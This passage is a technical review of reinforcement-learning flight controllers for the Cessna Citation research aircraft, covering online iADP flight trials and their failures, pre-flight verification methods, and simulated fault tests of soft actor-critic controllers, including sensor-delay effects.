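The verification paper does not explain the two failures at 40 degrees. Full flap alone cannot explain them, since the controller had twice flown with full flap when it began learning in that configuration, once in August and once earlier on the same December day. Both trials were slightly oscillatory, so the controller may have had little margin for a transition. Airspeed is another possible cause. Flaps at 40 degrees add a lot of drag, the Citation has no automatic throttle, and the controller's state includes neither airspeed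 nor altitude. Konatala and colleagues acknowledge that the controller cannot handle large changes in either.

They nevertheless count the requirement to adapt to different configurations as validated, and illustrate this with a 15-degree trial. The full table supports only the narrower conclusion that the controller can learn from scratch in all four configurations and keep control through small changes. It failed both times it faced the largest change in flight.

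### Conditions the flights did not cover

The team did not verify or validate four of the controller's 15 design specifications. These covered the quality of the response, turbulence and wind, engine failure, and handling qualities, which describe how easily a pilot can fly the aircraft through the controller. No pilot gave the controller commands in any trial, and it never had to control pitch and roll at the same time.

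In February 2017, in 't Veld and colleagues tested incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, a control method that does not learn, on the same aircraft in some of these conditions. The flights included turbulent layers of air, simulated engine failures and an instrument approach down to 2,000 feet. The evidence on how iADP handles faults comes from simulation, including tests on an F-16 model with a failed control surface.

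Konatala and colleagues suggest that such a controller could become a "potential lifeline in flight emergencies". One way to use it would be for the crew to switch it on after something has broken. It would then need 20 seconds or more of deliberate control-surface movements before it could help. Every Citation trial started from trimmed flight, but in an emergency the controller would have to start from whatever attitude the failure had left the aircraft in. The roll failures show how much can go wrong in that time, even on a healthy aircraft.

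Alternatively, the controller could already be engaged and learning when the fault occurs. Its model has a memory of a quarter of a second, so in principle it could adapt quickly. Only the last six December trials resemble this case. In those trials, the pilots made the change deliberately and the flaps took time to move, whereas a jammed surface or a failed engine would give less warning.

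## What could be checked before the Citation learner flew

Each Citation trial produced its own policy in the air, so the engineers tested the procedure that would generate the policies. They ran iADP from scratch on a simulated Citation under varied conditions and measured how well the aircraft followed its commands. Konatala and colleagues took most of their methods from clearance, the process of showing that a conventional control law is fit to fly.

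The pilots could override the controller whatever it did, so the crew's safety did not depend on these checks. Weiser and colleagues justify thorough verification on this aircraft mainly by the time and money it saves. The pre-flight work is therefore best judged by how well it predicted the learner's behaviour in flight.

### The fifteen specifications

Konatala and colleagues wrote 15 design specifications and marked the ones for which they had done any verification or validation. Grouped by the main evidence the team published, they are:

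| Main evidence | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Tolerance of different airspeeds and altitudes; tolerance of errors in the aircraft model; low sensitivity to the learning settings |
| Flight data, in some cases with simulation | Accurate tracking; adaptation to flaps and landing gear; reproducible results; no need for a prior model; low sensitivity to sensor noise, bias and delay; stable continuous learning |
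| Monitoring tools and post-flight analysis | Explainable learning; real-time monitoring |
| None | Learning in turbulence and wind; steady-state error, rise time and overshoot; tolerance of engine failure; handling qualities |

Six of the eleven specifications with evidence depend mainly on flight data, so nobody could have signed them off before the first flight.

The specifications also lack numerical thresholds for passing. For example, behaviour under model errors has to be "acceptable", and sensitivity to the sensors has to be as low as possible. Weiser and colleagues give numerical examples for conventional controllers on the same aircraft, including a rise time of 3 seconds for a 30-degree change in bank angle and a gain margin of 6 decibels. A 6-decibel gain margin means that the loop's gain can reach twice its design value before the loop becomes unstable, which is also the limit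 for the one-variable controller in the worked example.

An engineer can calculate this margin for a fixed linear control law. In iADP, the gain depends on the F, G and P the controller has learned so far. Konatala and colleagues say theory offers little help in setting safety margins for such a controller, so they simulated many cases instead.

Leaving out turbulence matters more for a learner such as iADP than for a fixed controller, which a gust disturbs only while it lasts. iADP also learns from the gust, because its estimator attributes every change in rotation rate to the aircraft's own motion or to the control surfaces. If a gust lifts the nose just as the elevator moves to lower it, the estimate of G shifts towards the wrong sign. Weiser and colleagues include gusts in their standard unit tests, so the team could probably have simulated this.

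Assessing handling qualities normally requires a pilot. DLR has a motion simulator for this, an industrial robot that carries a one-person cabin, but the iADP study excluded pilots. Konatala and colleagues left engine failure to later work, although recovering from failures is the main reason to build such a controller.

### From the desktop to the parked aircraft

In the first stage, called model-in-the-loop, the original Simulink version of the controller flew DASMAT, a six-degree-of-freedom computer model of the Citation. DASMAT's aerodynamic data come from the related Citation 500, with adjustments from flight tests. Its most detailed actuator model includes the air loads on the control surfaces, the behaviour of the cables and the servo controller of the fly-by-wire system. In the second stage, software-in-the-loop, the generated C code replaced the Simulink controller.

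Konatala and colleagues use the term "hardware-in-the-loop" for different tests in two papers, so their accounts of the third stage seem to conflict. In the verification paper, they write that they had planned hardware-in-the-loop simulations but could not run them. In the journal paper, they refer to hardware-in-the-loop ground tests.

The planned simulation would have connected the controller to a real-time model of the aircraft through DUECA, the software framework on the flight computer. Weiser and colleagues call this processor-in-the-loop. The team skipped this stage because it had no version of the aircraft model that could run in DUECA. It did carry out the ground tests, running the controller on the flight computer of the parked aircraft.

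For a ground test, engineers power up the aircraft so that its sensors feed the controller and the controller can move the surfaces. Weiser and colleagues list three checks from the August 2023 campaign:

- Engineers switch the controller on and watch for any jolt in the control surfaces.
- They move the angle-of-attack and sideslip vanes by hand and see whether the surfaces respond in the right direction.
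- They give stick and step commands and check the direction of the response.

They also run through the planned manoeuvres, and the final software has to pass the full ground test before it flies. These tests can expose crossed wires, reversed signals and software that runs too slowly. Speed was a concern for iADP, and the team used ground tests to find how large a window of data the computer could process when updating P.

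Weiser and colleagues point out that this is not a closed-loop test. With no air flowing over the tail, the elevator can move through its full range without pitching the aircraft. An INDI controller already has an estimate of control effectiveness, so engineers can push a vane by hand and check whether the controller's correction has the right sign. iADP has to learn that sign from the aircraft's response, which it can't observe while the aircraft is parked. On the ground, engineers could confirm that a positive elevator command produced a positive deflection, but not that the learner would learn how the deflection affects the aircraft.

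The flight computer therefore appears to have first run the learning code in a closed loop with a responding aircraft, real or simulated, during flight. A real-time simulation might have exposed timing problems between sensors that send data at different rates. Weiser and colleagues report that synchronising sensor signals is critical for INDI and difficult to test offline. Synchronisation also matters for iADP, because its estimator has to match each control movement with the response it caused.

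### Three airspeeds and a scheduled weight

The crew could not fix the flight conditions far in advance, because air traffic control assigned an altitude only a few hours before each trial and the pilots had to hold the speed by hand. Konatala and colleagues therefore simulated the pitch controller at 85, 95 and 105 metres per second, at an altitude of 2,000 metres. They used the same settings at each speed, and the tracking error was largest at the lowest speed.

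This follows from the formula for the control command. Control force is about 53 per cent greater at 105 metres per second than at 85. The penalty R on deflection stays the same, but each degree of elevator has less effect at low speed, so the controller leaves a larger error. In the earlier iADP example, which used invented numbers, one step of control left an error of 0.33 degrees per second. If those numbers apply at 95 metres per second, G varies with the square of airspeed and P stays fixed, the remaining error is 0.48 degrees per second at 85 metres per second and 0.24 at 105.

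The team responded by making the tracking weight Q depend on dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the airspeed. In simulation this reduced the total error and made it more even across the three speeds, so the team used the schedule in flight for both pitch and roll. The schedule should also have helped at different altitudes, although the published tests did not vary altitude. The highest trial took place at 3,650 metres, where the standard atmosphere is about 16 per cent less dense than at 2,000 metres.

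Scheduling Q with airspeed and altitude is a form of gain scheduling, the conventional technique that an adaptive controller is supposed to make less necessary. Konatala and colleagues argue that the controller remains model-free because the aircraft's sensors supply both measurements. They do, but the decision to schedule Q came from simulations of the Citation, and the size of the adjustment presumably did too.

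### Sensitivity to the learning settings

The engineers tuned the forgetting factor λ, the discount factor γ and the weights Q and R with DLR's optimisation software, MOPS. If slightly different values could make learning fail, success in the simulator would be weak evidence that learning would work in flight.

Konatala and colleagues varied γ and Q by 10 per cent in each direction and λ by 1 per cent. They recorded the total pitch-rate error over a simulated trial and the largest single change in the elevator command. Both measures changed smoothly, and higher values of γ and Q reduced the tracking error. The team did not vary R separately because the ratio of Q to R matters most.

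These percentages are hard to compare. Changing γ by 10 per cent keeps the effective horizon between about 1.6 and 1.8 steps, but lowering λ by only 1 per cent cuts the estimator's memory from 246 samples to 71. If the published range is taken literally, λ could also rise by 1 per cent to 1.006, and the estimator would then give old data more weight than new.

The result is still encouraging because the learner did not depend on one exact combination of settings. But total tracking error can fall while the ride gets worse. In flight, Konatala and colleagues found that a higher Q improved pitch tracking but made the response more oscillatory.

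The sensitivity test also left out when to freeze the model, a choice that proved crucial in the early flights. The length of the learning phases and the pattern of the opening control movements mattered too. None of these is a tuning parameter in the equations, but together they determine which data the learner gets.

### Searching for the worst aircraft

The simulated Citation is bound to be wrong in some respects, so the team looked for the errors that would degrade the learner's performance most. *Worst-case parameter search based clearance using parallel nonlinear programming methods* describes the general approach, which DLR calls anti-optimisation, as a search for the parameters and flight conditions that cause the worst violations of the clearance criteria.

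Konatala and colleagues let the following properties of the aircraft vary:

| Property | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Control-surface deflection | ±3% | ±3% |
| Centre of gravity | ±5 cm | ±3 cm |
| Moments of inertia | ±5% | ±10% in roll, ±8% in yaw |
| Damping and related effects of rotation | ±10% | ±10% |
| Control effectiveness | ±10% | ±10% |

A genetic algorithm carried out the search. It starts with a set of combinations, each defining a slightly different aircraft, and simulates the controller on all of them. It keeps the combinations that give the largest tracking error, mixes and mutates them to produce new ones, and repeats. The result is the aircraft on which the learner performs worst among those tried.

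A second optimiser then adjusted Q to improve the controller's performance on that aircraft. In the full procedure, engineers alternate between searching and retuning until the search finds no more unsatisfactory cases. They then simulate randomly chosen aircraft to estimate how often the controller would miss its requirements. Konatala and colleagues publish results for the search and the retuning.

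This method suits a learner because it needs no formula for the control law, only the ability to simulate it. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on COFCLUO, a European research project on the clearance of flight control laws, explains that a violation found this way is certain, at least for the model. Finding no violation shows that none exists only if the search has reached the global optimum, which a genetic algorithm cannot guarantee. COFCLUO also developed methods that can clear a whole region at once, but they require a specially structured approximation of the aircraft and its controller, which would be hard to produce for a control law that changes as it learns.

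The ranges are also narrow. A given command produces about 19 per cent more angular acceleration than in the nominal model when elevator effectiveness and deflection are both at their upper limits and the moment of inertia is at its lower limit. Flying at 105 instead of 85 metres per second increases the acceleration by 53 per cent. The search therefore covers ordinary uncertainty about an intact aircraft, but not the loss of half the elevator, which would be closer to the emergencies that motivate the work.

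### Whether a learner depends less on the simulator

Before the first flight, all closed-loop evidence came from a simulator. Online learning avoids training a policy on an inaccurate model, but the engineers still had to tune and test the learning procedure on such a model.

A defender of online learning could reply that this dependence on the simulator is much weaker. A fixed policy may rely on the simulator's value of control effectiveness, whereas iADP measures it in flight. If the simulated elevator is 19 per cent too weak, the learner should find the right value, and the simulation only has to show that it can do so for aircraft of roughly this kind. The flights partly support this argument. Settings tuned in simulation worked in most trials, and in the continuous-learning example that Konatala and colleagues compare, the responses look similar in flight and in both kinds of simulation.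 The engineers also found it quick to adapt the pitch controller to roll, because they had few aircraft-specific quantities to consider.

The reply holds for aerodynamics, but a learner depends more heavily on other parts of the simulator. A fixed control law needs measurements that are good enough to steer by. iADP must also infer cause and effect from tiny differences between successive measurements, so its tests need realistic sensor noise and delays.

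Simulation had pointed to this weakness almost three years before the first flights. *Design of Reinforcement Learning based Incremental Flight Control Laws* found in January 2020 that sensor bias had no significant effect on the simulated pitch controller, but noise and sensor delays made it perform worse. Filtering reduced the noise problem, and the thesis recommended dealing with the delays before any flight tests. Without accurate sensor models, simulation could reveal the problem but not how severe it would be on the aircraft.

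The seven unsuccessful trials can be set against the checks that came closest to covering them:

| Problem in flight | Trials | Closest pre-flight check | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign in G | 2 pitch | Simulated sensor errors; sign checks on the ground | No accurate sensor models; a parked aircraft does not pitch |
| Uneven response to the opening aileron pattern | 2 roll | Simulated learning phase | The team replaced the pattern only after the flights |
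| Training phase too short | 1 roll | Minimum learning time from simulation | P had not converged when the phase ended |
| Flaps moved to 40 degrees during learning | 2 roll | Simulated flap settings | Cause of failure not established |

The worst-case search varied properties of the aircraft, and none of the failures with a known cause came from those properties. The early failures came from the measurements and from the timing of the learning phases. A search over sensor delays, noise levels and freezing times would have been more relevant, though it would have needed better sensor models to give reliable results.

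The sensors only partly explain the failures. The roll trials failed partly because the Citation drifts away from wings-level flight. A good aerodynamic model should reproduce that tendency, though the real aircraft may have had small asymmetries that the model lacked. Konatala and colleagues mention in passing that at large flap angles and higher speeds the airflow separates and causes noticeable fluctuations, which may have contributed to the flap failures. The model represents the flaps through tables of aerodynamic data, which may not capture such unsteady flow well.

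Engineers can verify some properties of a learner without a simulator. They could write software that refuses to engage the controller if an elevator entry in G is positive or if P is not positive definite. They could verify this software with arbitrary matrices, because it has to give the right answer whatever the aircraft does. However, the sign check would build prior knowledge about the aircraft into a controller meant to need none. Refusing to engage is also safe only if the pilots can fly the aircraft without the controller.

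## A simulator-trained controller facing aircraft failures

The Citation's online learner needed little data, but *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that such methods can represent only a limited range of policies. A jammed rudder can couple an aircraft's pitching and rolling so strongly that separate controllers for each are no longer enough.

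In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained neural networks to control all three axes of a simulated Citation. They then froze the networks and tested them on six failures that had not occurred in training. They chose offline training partly because incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP), an online method whose critic learns the gradient of future cost, had run into trouble in earlier work. When IDHP had to learn the altitude loop as well as the inner loop, it failed in 24 per cent of runs.

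### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor together with two critics. Each critic estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. During training the actor produces a mean and a spread for each control command, and the algorithm draws the command at random from that distribution. The actor's objective rewards this randomness as well as good flying:

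maximise E[ Σ γⁱ·(r + η·H) ]

The entropy H measures how widely the policy spreads its actions, and the temperature η weights that entropy against the reward r. SAC adjusts η during training to keep the entropy above a target. For a controller with three outputs, the usual target is −3, which is the entropy of choosing each command uniformly from about 18 per cent of its range.

The entropy term keeps the actor from converging too early on a passable strategy. Dally and van Kampen also credit it with much of their controller's robustness. That is plausible, since a policy that performs well with random variations in its own commands should tolerate some variation in the aircraft. But they did not train a controller without the entropy term for comparison.

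SAC stores each transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer. Here the buffer held 50,000 transitions, or the last 500 seconds of simulated flight, and each update used 256 of them chosen at random. With one update per time step, the algorithm used each transition about 256 times on average before discarding it. Random selection prevents an update from depending entirely on one second of one manoeuvre.

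For each sampled transition, both critics move towards the same target:

y = r + γ·[min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − η·log π(a′|s′)]

Here a′ is a new action drawn from the current policy in the next state s′, and π(a′|s′) is its probability density. Taking the minimum reduces overestimation. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high critic estimates, and some of those estimates are too high. With a single critic, the error would enter the next target and could grow. Two separately initialised critics are less likely to overestimate the same action, so SAC uses the lower estimate. Both estimates in the target come from slowly updated copies of the critics, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly.

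After training, the controller stops drawing random actions and always applies the mean, which makes the policy deterministic.

### An altitude controller and an attitude controller

Dally and van Kampen used two SAC controllers, one inside the other. The outer network receives the altitude error and the current target pitch angle, and changes that target. The inner network receives nine numbers: the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip angle, the three rotation rates, and the current elevator, aileron and rudder commands. It has a little over 5,000 parameters. A conventional auto-throttle controls airspeed.

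The inner network's reward at each step is, in effect,

r = −⅓·[min(1, |pitch error|/30°) + min(1, |roll error|/30°) + min(1, |sideslip error|/7.5°)]

A sideslip error of 2 degrees is therefore penalised as much as a roll error of 8 degrees. Sideslip is weighted more heavily because sideslip angles are usually small. The outer network's reward works the same way, with a limit at an altitude error of 240 metres. The discount factor of 0.99 gives the networks a horizon of roughly 100 steps, or one second, compared with less than two steps for iADP.

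Neither reward penalises rapid control movements, and in early tests the network produced noisy surface commands. Dally and van Kampen therefore made it command increments, which are small changes to the current deflection, each at most a hundredth of the surface's limit. For the elevator, this means no more than 0.2 degrees per step in the nose-up direction, or 20 degrees per second.

### The cost of training

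The inner network trained for 500 episodes of 20 seconds each. At 100 steps per second, that is one million steps, or about 2.8 hours of simulated flight. The outer network then trained for another million steps with the finished inner network in place, which is another 2.8 hours at the same rate. Both networks trained on an intact aircraft starting at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second.

Training this controller on a real aircraft would take hours of flight, but its early behavior would be a bigger problem. A new network's commands are close to random, and each episode starts with the aircraft out of trim, so many early attempts would be unacceptable in flight. The online learner on the real Citation, by contrast, used 20 to 25 seconds of planned control movements before it took over.

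Most training runs also failed. Dally and van Kampen trained 27 pairs of networks under the same conditions, and only seven (26 per cent) met their standard for success, a tracking error of no more than 5 per cent on a standard manoeuvre. At that rate, a usable controller takes nearly four attempts on average, or about 21 hours of simulated flight. Performance sometimes dropped sharply even late in training, and they repeated the training until they had a satisfactory policy.

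They argue that this doesn't compromise safety in flight, because engineers can discard the bad policies beforehand. This is an advantage over learning in the air, but it depends heavily on the test used to select the policy. Two policies can pass a test on a healthy aircraft yet respond very differently to a jammed rudder. The published failure tests cover one selected controller, so they show that SAC can produce a policy that copes with these failures, but not how often it produces one.

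Later work has tried to make training more dependable. Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, modified SAC so that its critics estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, and found that learning became significantly more consistent. Homola, Li and van Kampen used uncertainty about returns to address safety and the amount of data that training needs. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary search for fault-tolerant control.

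### Six failures

On the undamaged aircraft, the controller flew a series of climbing turns with 40 degrees of bank and stayed within 15 metres of the commanded altitude. Its normalised mean absolute error (nMAE) was 2.64 per cent. Dally and van Kampen divide the average errors in altitude, roll and sideslip (but not pitch) by the range of the corresponding command, then average the three results. The sideslip command is always zero, so they use a range of 10 degrees for it.

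They then introduced each failure in mid-flight without changing any parameters. For comparison, they also trained a new inner network on each damaged aircraft.

| Failure | Original policy, fixed | Policy retrained on the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder jammed at −15° | Stable and completes the climb, with steady errors of about 15° in roll and 5° in pitch | Pitch and roll close to normal; sideslip error still large |
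| Ailerons 70% less effective | More than doubles aileron deflection; tracking almost unchanged and roll rate up to 6% lower | Almost the same, but slightly slower and with some pitch oscillation |
| Elevator travel cut to ±2.5° | Tracking little affected; maximum pitch rate about halved | Altitude error doubles; commands exceed the new limit for over 10 s |
| Part of horizontal tail lost | Quadruples elevator deflection; large pitch and altitude errors | Similar strategy; tracks most states well |
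| Icing | Doubles elevator deflection; altitude error of 20 m and speed 13% lower | Larger altitude error; worse roll and sideslip |
| 300 kg of cargo slides aft | Steady pitch error; large altitude error in descent | Removes most of the pitch error, but the nose sometimes pitches up suddenly |

Dally and van Kampen conclude that the fixed controller is robust to all six failures. They report no nMAE for these runs, so "robust" here means that the aircraft stayed stable and completed its task, in some cases with large errors.

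The cascade helped when the rudder jammed. The inner network left the pitch angle about 5 degrees off target, but the outer network raised the target until the aircraft climbed as commanded. Roll has no outer network to compensate, and its 15-degree error remained.

The controller commands increments, so it could keep moving a surface until these steady errors disappeared. But the network also receives the current deflection, and it can learn to associate a particular deflection with a particular error. Dally and van Kampen suspect that such an association caused the error after the cargo shift. The damaged aircraft needed an elevator position that the network had probably learned to use only for steep dives, so the controller did not deflect the elevator far enough.

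Several of the failures are also milder than they sound. In the one-variable example, losing 70 per cent of control effectiveness gives a ratio of 0.3, which is well inside the stable range, so the correction is slower but still in the right direction. The aileron, elevator and tail failures all weaken the controls in this way, and none of them makes a surface stronger than expected or reverses its effect.

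The simulated failures were also simplified. The researchers modelled the broken tail by reducing the elevator's effectiveness and the pitch damping by 70 per cent. They report that the failure did not affect rolling and yawing, but they changed only pitch-related coefficients, so any other result was unlikely. A real tail could break on one side and roll the aircraft. They represented icing as a 30 per cent loss of maximum lift and an increase of 0.06 in the drag coefficient, although ice can also build up unevenly.

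### Robustness and adaptation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Dally, 2021), the thesis behind the 2022 paper, describes two routes to fault tolerance. An *adaptive* controller changes its policy in flight to suit the damaged aircraft. A *robust* controller keeps the same policy, which has to be general enough to cope with the failure. A robust controller still reacts to a failure, even though its response to any given set of inputs stays the same. For example, when the ailerons weaken, the roll error lasts longer, so the network commands more aileron.

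The researchers retrained the policies that the 2022 paper calls "adaptive" in advance, not in flight, using a model of the exact failure. They acknowledge that engineers would not normally have such a model. By their count, retraining made performance worse or no better in five of the six cases. They attribute this to the difficulty of training on a damaged aircraft with an algorithm that already fails most of the time on a healthy one.

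This result is surprising, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously. If only about a quarter of training runs succeed, a retrained policy may perform poorly just because its run was unlucky. The comparison was also uneven, because with limited elevator travel the retrained policy had to begin its climb with the failure already present, which is harder than meeting it partway through. The count of five also seems to understate the benefit of retraining, which removed most of the pitch error after the cargo shift and helped with the jammed rudder.

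The experiment therefore does not show that robustness works better than adaptation in flight. It did not test an online learner that starts from a working policy and adjusts it using data from the damaged aircraft. *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning* (Teirlinck and van Kampen, 2024) and *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026) have since studied hybrid controllers of this kind.

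### Noise, gusts and other flight conditions

Training assumed ideal sensors. In a separate test, Dally and van Kampen added noise and constant errors based on the real Citation's sensors, along with two vertical gusts of 15 feet per second. At 90 metres per second, such a gust changes the angle of attack by about 3 degrees. The controller remained stable. Its errors were similar to those in the ideal case, and its commands were slightly noisier. The test did not include the sensor delays that caused problems for the online learner in flight. Neumark later examined differences in sensors and actuators in more detail.

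The controller also tracked the same manoeuvre from other starting conditions:

| Starting altitude | 90 m/s | 140 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 2.64% (training condition) | 1.95% |
| 5,000 m | 3.16% | 2.13% |

The result at 140 metres per second is the most impressive, because the control surfaces are then about 2.4 times as powerful as in training. That ratio would make the one-step controller in the worked example unstable, but the SAC policy tracked better at the higher speed, so it must correct errors more gently. The policy had more difficulty with different command shapes, and its error rose to 5 per cent on the faster of two sinusoidal commands, mainly because altitude responds slowly.

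All these tests used the simulation model on which the controller had trained, with some of its conditions or coefficients changed.

### Handling qualities and a simpler rival

Another SAC controller for the same aircraft was much less tolerant. In *Longitudinal Handling Qualities Evaluation for Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Flight Control*, Jansen and van Kampen (2025) trained a policy to follow a pilot's pitch-rate commands. Jansen's 2024 thesis, which contains the full results, compares plain SAC with a version that penalises the actor for giving different commands in nearly identical states. This smoothing raised the share of successful training runs from 26 to 53 per cent.

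Jansen also tuned two linear controllers by hand. Each multiplies the pitch-rate error and the pitch acceleration by fixed gains, and only the gain on the error differs between them. The table shows the average tracking error in training conditions, the worst error among five other cases (different speeds, altitudes and centres of gravity), and the effect of sensor noise. Elevator activity is the average speed at which the elevator moves.

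| Controller | Error in training conditions | Worst error elsewhere | Error with noise | Elevator activity with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 1.26% | 16.82% | 10.75% | 6.87°/s |
| Smoothed SAC | 3.61% | 5.48% | 8.36% | 0.44°/s |
| Linear, low gain | 7.69% | 9.36% | 9.30% | 0.45°/s |
| Linear, high gain | 1.27% | 1.68% | 1.79% | 4.27°/s |

At 2,000 metres and 140 metres per second, where Dally and van Kampen's controller had improved, plain SAC's error rose to 10.8 per cent. Although the task and training differed, this suggests that one trained SAC policy's robustness cannot be assumed for others. Noise made plain SAC move the elevator about 16 times as much, and Jansen judges the controller unusable in practice because of the wear.

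The high-gain linear controller tracked more accurately than smoothed SAC in every condition, also without gain scheduling. The table therefore doesn't support the thesis's conclusion that smoothed SAC outperforms the linear controllers in tracking and is a step towards eliminating gain scheduling. With noisy sensors, the high-gain controller did move the elevator excessively, far more than smoothed SAC. But its error gain was ten times that of the low-gain version. Jansen tested no gains in between, and a moderate one might have matched smoothed SAC with much less effort.

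The study's main contribution is a way to assess a neural network against established standards for handling qualities, which the online Citation tests did not cover. One measure used in these standards is the control anticipation parameter, the initial pitch acceleration divided by the load factor (the "g" that the pilot feels) once the response has settled. The aircraft feels sluggish if this value is too low and oversensitive if it is too high, and in either case the pilot may overcorrect and set off oscillations. Military standards set a range of 0.28 to 3.42 for Level 1, the category with the lowest pilot workload.

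To calculate such measures, Jansen approximated the fixed network with a linear controller near one flight condition, combined it with a linear model of the aircraft, and fitted a simple second-order model to the result. Jansen and van Kampen report Level 1 handling qualities in all conditions, but the ratings include only cases where the simple model fitted well. Jansen acknowledges in the thesis that the ratings therefore do not reflect plain SAC's poor tracking away from its training condition. No pilot flew the controller, even in a simulator.

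### Learning from less data

Simpler tasks may need far fewer than a million training steps. Alayón Blanco (2025), in *Towards Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, trained SAC to track slowly changing pitch and roll angles on a simulated Citation with ideal sensors. The average error fell below 1 degree after 2,600 steps (26 seconds of simulated flight) for pitch alone, and after 6,600 steps for pitch and roll together.

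These figures suggest that the difference in how much data deep networks and online learners need depends heavily on the task. They are not directly comparable with Dally and van Kampen's million steps, because the aircraft started in trim, the commands changed slowly, and the controller did not have to track altitude or sideslip.

Alayón Blanco mainly asked whether randomised ensemble double Q-learning (REDQ) could shorten training further. REDQ uses more critics and updates them several times per step, so it learns more from each transition. With three critics and three updates, the average pitch error reached 2.5 degrees after 1,000 steps, compared with 2,200 for SAC, but it then took longer than SAC to get below 1 degree (3,600 steps against 2,600). REDQ with five critics and five updates was slower still, and on the combined task it did not reach 1 degree within the comparison's 12,500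 steps.

The study trained about 30 controllers of each kind to 25,000 steps before testing them with faults, which shows the variation between policies better than testing one selected controller would. Nearly all coped when the control surfaces had only a quarter of their normal effect. A harder test forced the surfaces to 15 degrees for one second in each direction, then returned control to the policy. On separate pitch and roll tasks, every SAC controller recovered reasonably well. When one policy controlled both axes, a few SAC controllers had average roll errors of around 100 degrees, and the worst quarter of the five-critic group had errors of nearly 80 degrees or more. Alayón Blanco suspects the extra updates overfitted the policies to normal flight. SAC's slower learning may have helped it, because its controllers spent more of their training in unusual attitudes.

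## Sensor and actuator differences between simulator and aircraft

Dally and van Kampen trained their controller on exact, immediate measurements. On the real Citation, the pitch angle reaches the flight computer almost a tenth of a second late, and the elevator needs more than a second and a half to cross its full range. Neumark trained SAC controllers to follow a commanded pitch angle using only the elevator, in a simulator that left out most of these sensor and actuator effects. Neumark then switched the effects on separately and together to see which of them a trained policy could tolerate.

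### Measured properties of the Citation

Grondman, Looye and colleagues used flight data to work out how the Citation's sensors and actuators behave (*Design and flight testing of incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion based control laws*, 2018). Neumark combined their figures with values from the later iADP flights. In the table, "noise" is the standard deviation of the random error.

| Measurement | Noise | Constant error (bias) | Delay |
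|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate | 0.036°/s | 0.002°/s | 15 ms |
| Pitch angle | 0.002° | 0.23° | 90 ms |
| Angle of attack | 0.016° | 0.10° | 100 ms |
| Elevator position | 0.042° | 0.14° | 10 ms |

Sensor noise changes from one reading to the next. A policy that reacts strongly to pitch rate also reacts strongly to noise in the measurement, so the elevator moves even when the aircraft is steady.

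Sensor bias is a constant offset in a sensor's readings. If the pitch sensor reads 0.23 degrees too high, a controller that brings the measured pitch error to zero holds the nose 0.23 degrees too low.

Delay makes sensor readings out of date. When the nose is rising at 5 degrees per second, a pitch angle that is 90 milliseconds old is wrong by 0.45 degrees. The controller may keep correcting an error that is already gone. In the worked example, a one-step delay turned a perfect correction into an endless oscillation.

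The elevator also has a lag and a rate limit. With the lag alone, which has a time constant of 1/13 second, the elevator would cover 63 per cent of any commanded change in 77 milliseconds. The rate limit is about 20 degrees per second, so a movement of 10 degrees takes at least half a second. Because of the lag, the elevator reaches this limit only when it is more than about 1.5 degrees from its commanded position. Since the elevator falls further behind as commands get larger, a controller that handles small corrections well can lose stability during a large one.

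The simulator's aerodynamics may be wrong too, including the control effectiveness that determined stability in the worked example. Grondman and colleagues report that DASMAT's errors relative to Citation II flight data are 9 per cent for the longitudinal forces and 13 per cent for the pitching moment.

### Delay and the hidden part of the state

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the state contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action, but delay breaks this assumption. If a command takes 50 milliseconds to reach the elevator and the controller runs at 100 steps per second, five commands are on their way at any moment, and no sensor shows their effect yet. The controller should hold back if all five call for strong nose-up elevator, but act if all five are zero. The sensor readings can be identical in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current readings has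 to respond identically. This makes the problem partially observable. A late sensor has the same effect, because its reading dates from before the latest commands started to work.

If the delays are constant, adding the recent commands to the state restores the missing information. For the Citation, with 100 milliseconds of delay in the angle of attack and 10 in the elevator command, that would take eleven past commands. Neumark decided against this method because the list becomes computationally demanding for systems with long delays and many actuators, but eleven extra numbers for a single elevator would add very little computation. A network with this list and no memory would have been a useful comparison.

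Neumark instead gave the network a memory, in the form of a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer. The layer stores a set of numbers c, called the cell state, and updates it at every step:

c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·c̃(t)

Here c̃ is new information that the layer computes from the current input and its own previous output. The "gates" f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, determine how much of the old content the layer keeps and how much of the new information it adds. Training sets the weights that produce c̃, f and i.

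If f were always 0.9 and i always 0.1, the cell would compute a running average. This would reduce random noise to about 23 per cent of its original size, but the average would lag the true value by about nine steps, or 90 milliseconds. An ordinary filter has this trade-off between noise and delay. An LSTM layer may do better because its gates can change at each step and because it can also store past commands, which the network can use to predict what the aircraft is about to do.

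SAC normally learns from transitions picked at random from its buffer, but a network with memory must be trained on them in order. Neumark therefore trained the memory network on sequences of 64 consecutive steps, or 0.64 seconds of flight, and put an LSTM layer in both the actor and the critics.

### Training without a rate limit

All the agents trained on a linear model of the Citation's pitching motion at 90 metres per second and an altitude of 2,000 metres. Each trained for 320,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of simulated flight, on sine-wave pitch commands of up to 5 degrees. The policy received six numbers: the pitch rate, the angle of attack, the pitch angle, the commanded pitch angle, the elevator's measured position and the latest elevator command.

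A reward for accurate pitch angle has an obvious loophole. The pitch rate can oscillate violently while the angle hardly changes, so a policy can score well and still shake the aircraft. The reward was

r = −(180/π)·(pitch error)², but never below −1

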